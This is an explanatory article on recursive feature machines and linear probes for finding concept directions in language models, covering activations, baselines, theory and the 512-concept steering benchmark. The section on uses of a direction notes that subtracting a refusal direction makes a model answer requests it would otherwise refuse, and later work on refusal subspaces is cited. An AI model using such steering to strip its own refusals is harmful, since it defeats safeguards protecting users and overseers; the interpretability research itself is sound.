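# Gradient outer product methods for finding concept directions and steering language models

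## Concept directions and the usual ways of finding them

Gradient outer product methods find *concept directions* in a language model. These are directions in the space of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that correspond to something a person can name, such as refusal, positive sentiment or a fear of marriage. The main method of this kind, the recursive feature machine, fits a predictor to the activations and uses the predictor's gradients to find the direction that matters most for the concept. Researchers detect the concept in a text by measuring how far the text's activations lie along this direction. They also add the direction to the activations while the model generates text, which pushes the output towards the concept without retraining. Older, simpler methods also find concept directions, and they are the baselines for judging the newer method.

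### From a prompt to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are sub-word units: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. Software cuts the prompt into $T$ tokens and codes each as a vector with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix $X$ with one row per token. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write the rest of the computation as a chain:

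$$A_1(X) = E(X), \qquad A_\ell(X) = B_\ell(A_{\ell-1}(X)) \ \text{ for } \ell = 2,\dots,L, \qquad f(X) = R(A_L(X)).$$

The embedding $E$ turns each token into a vector of $k$ numbers, where $k$ is several thousand in a mid-sized model. Each $B_\ell$ is a transformer block, or *layer*. The readout $R$ turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token; the model samples one, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation. Row $t$ of $A_\ell(X)$ is the *activation* of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an open-weight model from Meta used repeatedly in these experiments, has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations.

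Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of vectors from that token and earlier ones. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to it. Because both parts add to the vector rather than overwrite it, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 still feeds into layer 20. Only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt, because attention doesn't include later tokens, so most methods take activations from the last token or one close to it.

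### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions predates today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that, in the word vectors of a small language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If that holds generally, adding one fixed vector to the vector for any male word gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. Such arithmetic is less reliable than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

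The survey credits Elhage and colleagues (2022) with popularizing the modern statement: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts this as a formula,

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where $h$ is an activation and each $c_i$ is the vector of one concept present in the text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the image of sliders. An activation is a point in a space of very many dimensions, and it lies more or less far along thousands of directions at once, each a slider for some feature. On this picture steering is no great mystery, because adding more of $c_i$ moves one slider.

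How much of a hypothesis this is remains unclear. The strong version, that a network represents *all* its features as directions, already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that *some* features are directions, can hardly fail. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts. They also split it in two. A feature $y(x)$ is linearly *formed* at a layer if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ predict it from the activation $h(x)$ with a small enough average loss:

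$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{loss}(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\,\big] \le \delta .$$

The model *uses* the representation if altering it changes the output in the corresponding way. A feature can pass the first test without passing this one.

Whether a linear predictor finds a concept can depend on exactly how the concept is defined. Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for the board position inside a model trained on records of the game Othello. Linear predictors of whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers used "my stone" and "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The first result alone would have looked like evidence against linearity, but the accuracy was low because of the concept the researchers had chosen.

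Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separately formalize measuring a concept with a linear predictor and changing it by adding a vector, and show that a suitable inner product unifies the two. Lee and colleagues point out that these guarantees cover only the last layer. In experiments, however, linear structure has repeatedly been clearest, and steering strongest, in the middle layers. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch, and the support for steering middle layers is purely experimental.

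### The common recipe

The usual procedure varies little from paper to paper. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, start from 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make it" and put each into a prompt that asks for thoughts on it. They add a prefix to half the prompts to invoke the concept, for example an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They label the prompts with the prefix 1 and the rest 0. Without changing the model's weights, they run every prompt through it, record the activation of one chosen token at each layer, and compute for each layer a vector that separates the two groups.

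A prefix is only one way to get labels. To distinguish Isaac Newton from Cam Newton, an American football quarterback, Beaglehole and colleagues took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and put before each one the question of whether the fact was about Isaac Newton. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which gave this line of work its name, used a template that ends by asking how much of the concept is in a passage, so that the model must compute something about the concept at the token where the researchers take the activation. These methods need little data. Zou and colleagues found that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) used between 50 and 200 labelled prompts per task.

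### Turning labelled activations into a direction

At a fixed layer and token position, let $x_i$ be the activation for prompt $i$ and $y_i$ the prompt's label. The concept is present in $n_1$ prompts and absent from the other $n_0$.

**Difference of means** subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} x_i .$$

Dividing $v$ by its length gives the concept direction. The method has nothing to tune. Zou and colleagues call it supervised, but Beaglehole and colleagues do not. "Supervised" seems the more natural description, because the calculation requires knowing which group each prompt belongs to.

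**Linear probes** are predictors of the label from the activation. A linear regression probe finds the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y,$$

where the rows of $H$ are the activations and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. A logistic regression probe models the probability of the concept as $\sigma(w^\top x)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and minimizes

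$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(w^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(w^\top x_i)) \,\big],$$

usually with a similar penalty. In both cases the direction is $w$ divided by its length, which stands at right angles to the boundary between the classes.

Linear regression is closely related to difference of means. If we first subtract the overall average from the activations and from the labels, $H^\top y$ is the difference of means times a constant. The inverse matrix in front then shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot for any reason. When $\lambda$ is very large, this correction fades and the probe's direction approaches that of the difference of means.

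**Principal component analysis of paired differences** came into this field with Zou and colleagues, as part of a procedure they named linear artificial tomography. It pairs each prompt that has the concept with one that lacks it, takes the difference of their activations, and gives each difference a random sign:

$$d_i = s_i\,(x_i^{+} - x_i^{-}), \qquad s_i \in \{-1,+1\}.$$

The concept direction is the top eigenvector of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$, the line along which the differences spread most. The differences are given random signs because ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts the average, and the average difference is the shift we want to find. Flipping half the signs brings the average close to zero, so subtracting it doesn't remove the common shift. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the sign that makes projections onto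 the vector correlate positively with the labels.

Difference of means and the paired analysis accept only yes-or-no concepts. Regression can also take graded labels, such as a product rating from one to five.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that needs no labels. Researchers train it on a large set of activations, and its only objective is to rebuild each activation using a few of its many units. Each unit has a direction, and the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of the active units' directions. This is the sum of concept vectors from the formula above, except that researchers have to identify the concepts afterwards by looking at the texts that make each unit active. Features found this way include words beginning with "w", in a small model called Pythia-70M, and the Golden Gate Bridge, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified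 the bridge feature, the model's text shifted toward the subject of the bridge.

The method can therefore find concepts that no one thought to label. But it produces features first, so someone who already has a concept in mind, such as harmfulness, must pick it out from the many features, which Beaglehole and colleagues note is the main difficulty. Labelled methods start with the concept and look for its direction.

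### Two uses of one direction

For *detection*, also called monitoring, one takes the dot product of an activation with the concept direction, $x^\top v$, and treats a high value as a sign that the concept is present. For *steering*, one changes the activations while the model generates:

$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \varepsilon\, v_\ell .$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $v_\ell$ is that layer's concept direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the *steering coefficient*. A positive coefficient steers the model towards the concept, and a negative one steers it away. For example, subtracting a refusal direction makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers typically apply the change to every token at their chosen layers. Some papers steer nearly all layers, and others only a subset.

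Since $v_\ell$ has length one, the coefficient $\varepsilon$ is the distance each activation moves, and the right value depends on the model. In their main experiments, Davarmanesh and colleagues used coefficients between 0.4 and 1 for Llama models and between 6 and 21 for Qwen models. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the typical size of the activations. A coefficient that is too small leaves the output unchanged, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent, so researchers usually try a range of values and keep the one whose outputs score best.

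It is tempting to assume that a good detector will steer well. Zou and colleagues warned early on that it might not, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose activations have just two coordinates, and the concept shifts the average by one unit in each. Within each group the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second, which is noisier, variance 9. The methods then give these answers:

| Method | Direction | Where it points |
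|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 45° from the first axis |
| Linear regression, no penalty | (1, 1/9) | about 6° from the first axis |
| Paired differences, pairs drawn at random | (1, 16) | about 4° from the second axis |

The regression direction is the best detector of the three because it discounts the noisy coordinate. However, it is poorly suited to shifting an average prompt without the concept to the position of an average prompt with it, which takes a step along (1, 1). The paired analysis mostly finds the noise, but it would recover (1, 1) if the prompts in each pair differed only in the concept. This fits the finding of Zou and colleagues that pairing helps when the two prompts are otherwise similar. Real activations have thousands of coordinates and may be easier or harder for these methods than this example, so only experiments can rank the methods.

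Beaglehole and colleagues draw a similar picture of two elongated clouds of points, and say they are puzzled that steering works. A classifier can easily tell English from Chinese because the two share almost no characters. It is unclear why the vector it finds, when added at each layer, makes a model answer an English question in Chinese.

Every labelled method described so far is linear and looks for one direction along which the two groups differ. If the concept depends nonlinearly on the activations, or on several directions jointly, a linear method can miss part of it. The recursive feature machine instead fits a nonlinear predictor and uses the direction along which the predictor's output changes most, averaged over the training prompts. Does this find better directions than a probe or the difference between two averages? And when steering works, how much is due to the direction, and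 how much to the token, layers and coefficient, which researchers must choose with any method?

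## How a recursive feature machine finds a direction

A recursive feature machine (RFM) works in rounds. In each round, it fits a predictor to the labelled activations of one layer, then averages the outer products of the predictor's gradients at the training prompts. It uses the resulting matrix to change how the next predictor measures distance. The concept direction is the one in which the last predictor is steepest on average.

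### Origins

The algorithm is older than its use on language models. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, set out to explain how neural networks learn which parts of their input matter. A version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2024. They proposed that the weights $W$ of a trained layer reflect the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive:

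$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top ,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and $f$ is the part of the network from that layer onwards. They proved this only in special cases. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85.

The right-hand side is the *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP. It can be computed for any differentiable predictor, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried it on kernel machines, an older family of predictors that normally compare inputs by a fixed measure of distance. On the same 121 tasks, the resulting RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy. The same kernel with its distance left fixed averaged 83.8%, so the AGOP itself added about 1.6 percentage points. Neural networks averaged 79.4% and took five hours of computing, compared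 with 40 minutes for the RFMs. The underlying idea has a long history in statistics; Härdle and Stoker were already using average derivatives in 1989.

The AGOP can pick out a feature that correlates with a concept instead of the concept itself. In one experiment, the AGOP of a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces showed that the network's output was most sensitive to pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered the network's accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. The AGOP had correctly identified that the network relied on the eyes rather than on lipstick. Similarly, if every prompt that has a concept also shares some unrelated wording, the direction found in a language model may reflect the wording. Linear methods have the same weakness.

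### The predictor

Take the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of $n$ labelled prompts at one layer and one token position, each a vector of $d$ numbers, with labels $y_i$ that are usually 1 or 0. Beaglehole and colleagues measure the similarity of two activations with a Laplace kernel:

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\,\lVert x-z\rVert_M\Big), \qquad \lVert u\rVert_M = \sqrt{u^\top M u}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the activations are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The *bandwidth* $L$ sets how fast it falls. The $d \times d$ matrix $M$, which has no negative eigenvalues, sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. If its first diagonal entry were 4 instead of 1, a difference in the first coordinate would count double.

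The predictor is a weighted sum of similarities to the training prompts:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,K_M(x,x_i), \qquad \alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of similarities between training prompts. This is *kernel ridge regression*. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, presents it as the solution of a familiar kind of problem, which is to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the complexity of $f$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty, as it does for a linear regression probe. With $\lambda = 0$ the predictor reproduces the training labels exactly, and a larger value makes it smoother. Unlike a neural network, it needs no training by small steps, because the formula gives the weights $\alpha$ directly.

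The method works with graded labels as well as labels of 0 and 1. For several categories, Beaglehole and colleagues give each category its own output and average the AGOP over the outputs. They leave a constant offset out of both the predictor and the linear methods they compare it with, because they found that when the fit included one, the resulting directions were worse for steering.

### From slopes to a direction

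The next step is to differentiate $f$ with respect to the activation $x$. This is a calculation on the kernel predictor alone and doesn't involve differentiating the language model. It gives

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,K_M(x,x_i)\,\frac{M(x_i-x)}{\lVert x_i-x\rVert_M}.$$

When $M$ is the identity, the gradient at $x$ is a sum of vectors, one for each training prompt. Each vector points from $x$ towards its prompt if the weight $\alpha_i$ is positive and away from it if the weight is negative, and it is longer when the prompt is closer to $x$. If $x$ is itself a training prompt, the sum omits that prompt's own term, because the kernel has a sharp peak there and its gradient is undefined.

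The AGOP then replaces $M$:

$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

For any unit vector $u$,

$$u^\top M_{\text{new}}\,u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u\cdot\nabla f(x_i)\big)^2 ,$$

which is the average squared slope of the predictor in the direction $u$. A diagonal entry of the matrix is this quantity for a single coordinate. An off-diagonal entry, as Pasternak explains, measures how far the slopes in two coordinates go together.

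With the new $M$, activations that differ in a steep direction count as further apart than before, and differences in a flat direction hardly count. Using this distance is equivalent to multiplying every activation by $M^{1/2}$ and refitting the predictor with the ordinary kernel. The slopes of the new fit give another $M$, and the process repeats.

There is no standard test for when to stop iterating. Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight rounds at each layer for yes-or-no concepts and three for a task with six categories. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) chose the number of rounds by accuracy on held-out prompts and often settled on six.

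The result can depend heavily on the bandwidth and penalty. In Winninger's experiments, most failures happened when the algorithm missed the main direction in its first steps. Winninger's remedy was to start with a matrix built from the weights $w$ of a linear probe and the ten directions in which activations vary most, and to blend each new $M$ with the previous one. The ten extra directions are essential because if $M$ were just $ww^\top$, the kernel would measure differences only along $w$, every gradient would be a multiple of $w$, and the algorithm could only return the probe's direction. Winninger tested this starting point on four layers of one model and does not claim it is the best.

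After the last round, the concept direction $v$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, scaled to length one. The average squared slope is largest along this direction. The other eigenvectors give further directions at right angles to $v$, and Winninger uses several of them for refusal.

The sign of $v$ is arbitrary, as in the paired analysis, and Beaglehole and colleagues fix it the same way, by choosing the sign that makes the projections $v\cdot x_i$ correlate positively with the labels. The sign does not matter for detection, because a classifier trained on the projections can adapt to either one, but steering with the wrong sign pushes the model away from the concept.

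### Where a linear probe gives the same answer

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The concept shifts the average by $(1,3)$, and within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 9. Difference of means gives the direction $(1,3)$. A linear classifier divides each part of the shift by the variance of that coordinate, which gives $(1/1,\,3/9) = (1,\,1/3)$, the same direction as $(3,1)$. The cosine between the two directions is

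$$\frac{(1,3)\cdot(3,1)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6,$$

so they are 53° apart.

Now compute the AGOP of the linear classifier. The gradient of $f(x) = w\cdot x$ is $w$ at every point, so averaging changes nothing:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w w^\top = w w^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } w = (3,1).$$

The AGOP has eigenvalue 10 for the direction $(3,1)$ and eigenvalue 0 for the perpendicular direction $(1,-3)$. The top eigenvector of a linear predictor's AGOP therefore gives the direction of the predictor's weights.

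A nonlinear predictor wouldn't help here. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions, the true probability of the concept is $\sigma(w\cdot x + b)$, where $w$ is the linear classifier's weight vector, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gradient of this probability varies in size from point to point, but it is always a multiple of $w$. An RFM that learned the probability perfectly would therefore return $(3,1)$, as the probe does.

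As in the earlier two-coordinate example, the classifier's direction is the better detector (it classifies 76% of Gaussian examples correctly, against 71% for the difference of means), while the difference of means is the better step from one class average to the other. Because the AGOP can return the probe's direction, we learn little about the gradient outer product from an experiment in which an RFM beats difference of means unless a linear probe is tested in the same way.

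### Where linear methods find nothing

The AGOP has a clear advantage over the difference of means and linear regression when a concept depends on the size of a coordinate but not its sign. Let $x_1$ take the values $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$ equally often, let $x_2$ be symmetric noise, and let the label be 1 when $|x_1| = 3$ and 0 otherwise. Both classes have mean $(0,0)$, so the difference of means is the zero vector. The linear regression weights are also zero, because $x_1$ is uncorrelated with the label.

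The predictor $f(x) = (x_1^2-1)/8$ reproduces the labels exactly. Its slope in the first coordinate is $x_1/4$, and its slope in the second is zero:

| $x_1$ | Label | Slope | Slope squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.5625 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3125 |

The slopes average to zero, but the AGOP averages their squares, which don't cancel. Its first diagonal entry is 0.3125 and all its other entries are zero, so its top eigenvector lies along the first axis. This calculation assumes that the predictor has already learned the rule, which can require a lot of data in high dimensions.

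This works well for detection, since a classifier can use the size of the projection onto $v$, but it is much less useful for steering. The correlation that should fix the sign is zero, so in a finite sample the sign is random. If it is positive, adding one unit of $v$ moves an input from $x_1 = 1$ to $2$ and raises $f$ from 0 to 0.375, but it also moves an input from $-1$ to $0$ and lowers $f$ to $-0.125$. For half the inputs, adding $v$ initially lowers $f$. A step of four units would bring both of these inputs to 3 or beyond, but it would also move an input from $-3$, where the concept is present, to $1$, where it is absent.

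Both examples follow from one identity. Write $g_i$ for the gradient at prompt $i$ and $\bar g$ for the average gradient. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top = \bar g\,\bar g^\top + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-\bar g)(g_i-\bar g)^\top .$$

The AGOP combines the average gradient with the variation in gradients between prompts. Linear regression captures only the average. For Gaussian activations and unlimited data, its weights equal the average gradient of the true function, by Stein's lemma. A linear predictor has the same gradient for every prompt, so the variation is zero. In the example just given, the average gradient is zero.

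An RFM can beat a linear probe at steering only in cases between these two examples. The slopes have to differ in direction between prompts, because otherwise the two methods agree, but enough of them must point the same way for adding a single fixed vector to make sense. It isn't clear how many concepts in language models meet both conditions. A fixed vector does steer many concepts, so those concepts at least can't resemble the second example very closely.

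### A few hundred prompts in thousands of dimensions

Language-model experiments usually have far fewer data points than coordinates, whereas toy examples have far more. An activation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 4,096 coordinates, but Davarmanesh and colleagues use 400 prompts per concept, and Beaglehole and colleagues use as few as 64.

The gradient formula shows that in the first round, when $M$ is the identity, every gradient is a weighted sum of differences $x_i - x_j$ between training activations. The differences between $n$ points span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so with 400 prompts the AGOP has rank at most 399, and at least 3,697 directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In each later round, every gradient is $M$ times such a sum, so it stays inside the space that $M$ already covers, and the directions with a zero eigenvalue after the first round keep it.

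Difference of means has the same restriction, since it is also a weighted sum of differences between training activations, and so does linear regression once we subtract the averages. The directions from all these methods lie in the same few hundred dimensions, and the methods differ in how they weight the prompts.

When there are fewer points than coordinates, and no point is a linear combination of the others, a linear function can fit any set of labels exactly. A linear probe can therefore fit 400 training prompts perfectly even if the concept depends on the activations in a complicated way. Accuracy on the training prompts can't show whether a nonlinear predictor is better than a linear probe, so the two have to be compared on prompts outside the training set or on steered text.

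All the methods find roughly the same direction in the extreme case where the training activations are equidistant and each class has the same number of them. Points scattered evenly in a space of very many dimensions come close to being equidistant. When they are exactly equidistant, the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are all equal, so the weights $\alpha_i$ take one value for prompts with the concept and another for the rest. These two values are nearly equal in size with opposite signs, unless the bandwidth is very small. The sum over prompts in the gradient formula is then roughly a multiple of the difference of means at every training prompt, and so is the top eigenvector. Ridge regression with a centred fit gives the same direction, because equidistant points vary equally in every direction they span.

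Real activations are not equidistant. Some prompts have more similar activations than others, and activations vary much more along some directions than others. Any difference between the methods comes from how they handle this unevenness.

### Running cost

The language model has to process each prompt once, and every method needs that. After that, the costs of one RFM round depend on the number of prompts $n$ and the number of coordinates $d$. Winninger gives estimates for about 1,000 prompts and 5,000 coordinates:

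| Step | Order of cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities between all pairs of prompts | $n^2d$ | $5\times10^{9}$ |
| Solving for the weights $\alpha$ | $n^3$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Eigenvectors of the $d\times d$ matrix | $d^3$ | $1.25\times10^{11}$ |

The whole computation took seconds on a laptop with a good graphics card. Winninger says the similarities take the most computation, but by these formulas a full set of eigenvectors takes 25 times as much. Because the AGOP has low rank, one can avoid this extra computation. If $G$ is the matrix whose rows are the $n$ gradients, the AGOP is $G^\top G/n$, and one can get its top eigenvector from the much smaller $n\times n$ matrix $GG^\top$.

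Tuning multiplies the number of fits. Beaglehole and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data and tried six bandwidths and five penalties. With eight rounds for each of the 30 combinations, that makes 240 fits per layer, or about 7,700 for all 32 layers of the Llama model. This still takes little compute with a few hundred prompts. More importantly, the methods they compared did not get equal tuning. They tried 11 penalties for linear regression and used a software package's default settings for logistic regression, while difference of means has nothing to tune. Some of an RFM's lead over these baselines could come from the larger search.

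Winninger and Beaglehole et al. both search for the settings that best predict held-out labels, but these may not be the settings that steer the model best.

### What theory guarantees

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask when the AGOP finds the right directions. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, study *multi-index models*, in which the label depends on the input only through a few directions:

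$$y = h(Ux) + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $U$ has $r$ rows, one for each relevant direction, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. These rows span the *central subspace*. If we knew the true function, we could find this subspace from its AGOP, because the function does not change in directions perpendicular to the subspace. In practice we have only a fitted predictor, which may be poor.

Their theorem shows that a kernel fit can approximately recover the relevant directions even when it predicts the label poorly. Suppose $h$ is a polynomial whose terms up to some low degree $p$ already vary in every relevant direction. Then, with a little over $d^{\,p}$ examples, the top $r$ eigenvectors of the AGOP from a single kernel fit nearly span the central subspace, and the approximation improves as $d$ grows. Predicting the label accurately can take far more examples, about $d$ to the power of the polynomial's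 full degree.

One test function depends on a single direction $z$ and is the sum of a linear term and a fourth-degree polynomial, each responsible for half of the label's variance. In 100 dimensions, accurate prediction takes about $100^4$, or 100 million, examples. Recovering the direction should take not many more than 100 examples, because the linear term alone is enough to identify it. In simulations with a Gaussian kernel, the estimated direction became accurate while the prediction error was still large, consistent with the theory, and later rounds of the RFM improved both.

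They also prove that the first update of $M$ stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others at roughly their original scale. Their version of the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity to $M$, so no direction drops to zero, and rescales $M$ after each round. How much the second fit gains from the stretching remains a conjecture.

The conditions are far from those of a steering experiment:

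- *The inputs.* Zhu and colleagues assume that each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the others. Coordinates of real activations are correlated and vary by different amounts. A prefix that invokes a concept can also split the activations into two separate clouds.
- *The kernel.* The proof needs a kernel that is smooth where two inputs coincide. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak there.
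- *The relevant directions.* No single coordinate may carry too much of the central subspace. Nobody knows this in advance for a given concept, although simulations suggest that recovery can succeed when the condition fails.
- *The number of examples.* Even a linear dependence requires more than $d$ examples, which is more than 4,096 for the Llama model. A concept that depends only on the size of a projection has no linear part, so the bound rises to over $4{,}096^2$, or about 17 million.

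The shortage of examples is the most serious of these. Read literally, the theorem covers 400 prompts only in the case $p = 0$, where the predictor learns only the average label. A constant has no slope, so there is no direction to recover. The method may still work, since the conditions are sufficient and perhaps not necessary. Prompts with a strong prefix may shift activations so much and so consistently that a few dozen are enough to locate the shift, but a linear method would also find such a shift. The theorem requires the most data for the kind of concept where an RFM has the clearest theoretical advantage.

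*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the kernel predictor with a linear one to follow the algorithm round by round. The analysis assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions, without extreme values, and that a low-rank matrix maps inputs to outputs. With unlimited data, the first update identifies the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates only reweight the directions within it. With $n$ examples, the error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ in every round. It doesn't build up, even though each round reuses the same data.

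This guarantee also holds only with at least as many examples as dimensions, up to a constant factor. With $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates and $n = 400$ prompts, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 3.2, so the bound is of no use. When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the learned directions may also rotate from round to round. Cheng and colleagues ran the algorithm on web text and gene-expression data that violate their assumptions, and the error still shrank at roughly the predicted rate on the text. However, those experiments used about a billion examples for 20,000 coordinates.

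Another of their results holds for any dataset and bears more directly on concept directions. Linear RFMs converge to the solution of a known optimization problem. For a single label, that problem is to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the updates stable. Setting the derivative to zero gives

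$$w = \big(H^\top H + \lambda' I\big)^{-1}H^\top y, \qquad \lambda' = \frac{n\lambda}{\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert^2+\epsilon}},$$

where the rows of $H$ are the inputs. This is the formula for an ordinary ridge regression probe with a particular penalty. For one yes-or-no concept, then, repeating the AGOP update with a linear predictor eventually produces a linear probe and nothing more. If a kernel RFM finds a better direction than a well-tuned probe, the improvement must come from the nonlinearity of its predictor.

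Wrong labels are another practical concern. Zhu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues allow for random noise in the labels, but a prefix meant to invoke a concept may have little effect on some prompts, which are then labeled 1 even though the concept is absent. Pasternak found that RFMs fell behind neural networks when the training labels were noisy or the classes were uneven. Those experiments were on modular arithmetic, and it is unclear how far the result applies to activations, where it is more relevant to compare RFMs with linear probes trained on the same faulty labels.

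## The first steering experiments: 512 concepts, program translation and product ratings

Beaglehole and colleagues carried out the first steering experiments with recursive feature machines (RFMs). The first version of their paper, from February 2025, compared RFMs with four other ways of finding a concept direction. The second version, from May 2025, added an experiment on 512 concepts and took a new title, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. *Science* published the study in February 2026. The 512-concept experiment is better evidence of how widely steering works, but the earlier comparison is more useful for testing whether the gradient outer product is responsible for the results, because it compares RFMs with linear probes on the same tasks.

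### 512 concepts in five classes

The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), moods ("boastful", "detachedly amused"), experts (a medievalist, a social influencer), people who love a particular place (Boston, Kuala Lumpur), and named people for the model to impersonate (Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson).

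For the concept "conspiracy theorist", MIT News describes 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (Patringenaru, 2026) reports that finding and applying a direction takes fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. This is much less compute than retraining a model or training a sparse autoencoder takes, but more than a linear probe or the difference of means needs.

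Checking whether the steering worked takes much longer. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, describe the procedure. The steered model answers five questions about each concept, the same five for every concept in a class, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the answers. The researchers must generate and judge 2,560 answers for every steering coefficient they try. They then keep each concept's best score across the coefficients.

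Keeping the best score makes steering look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model's answers fit the concept half the time at every coefficient, and the researchers try five coefficients. If the results are independent, the best of the five scores averages 75% instead of 50%. Answers at neighbouring coefficients resemble each other, so the true inflation is probably smaller. The inflation affects every method, but methods whose results vary more between coefficients gain more from it.

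The benchmark is also less varied than you might expect from 512 concepts. The concepts within a class share the same five questions and one template, with a different fear or city filled in each time, so the whole benchmark uses five templates and 25 questions. If part of the set-up works badly for fears, about 100 concepts can fail together.

When Davarmanesh and colleagues re-ran the benchmark on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the original choice of token, steering with the RFM succeeded for 49.3% of the concepts. MIT News therefore overstated the results for at least this model when it reported that the team had proved the method could steer more than 500 concepts.

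In one striking example, the researchers steered a large model that accepts images towards "conspiracy theorist" and asked it about the "Blue Marble", the photograph of Earth taken on Apollo 17. The model said the picture was part of a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat.

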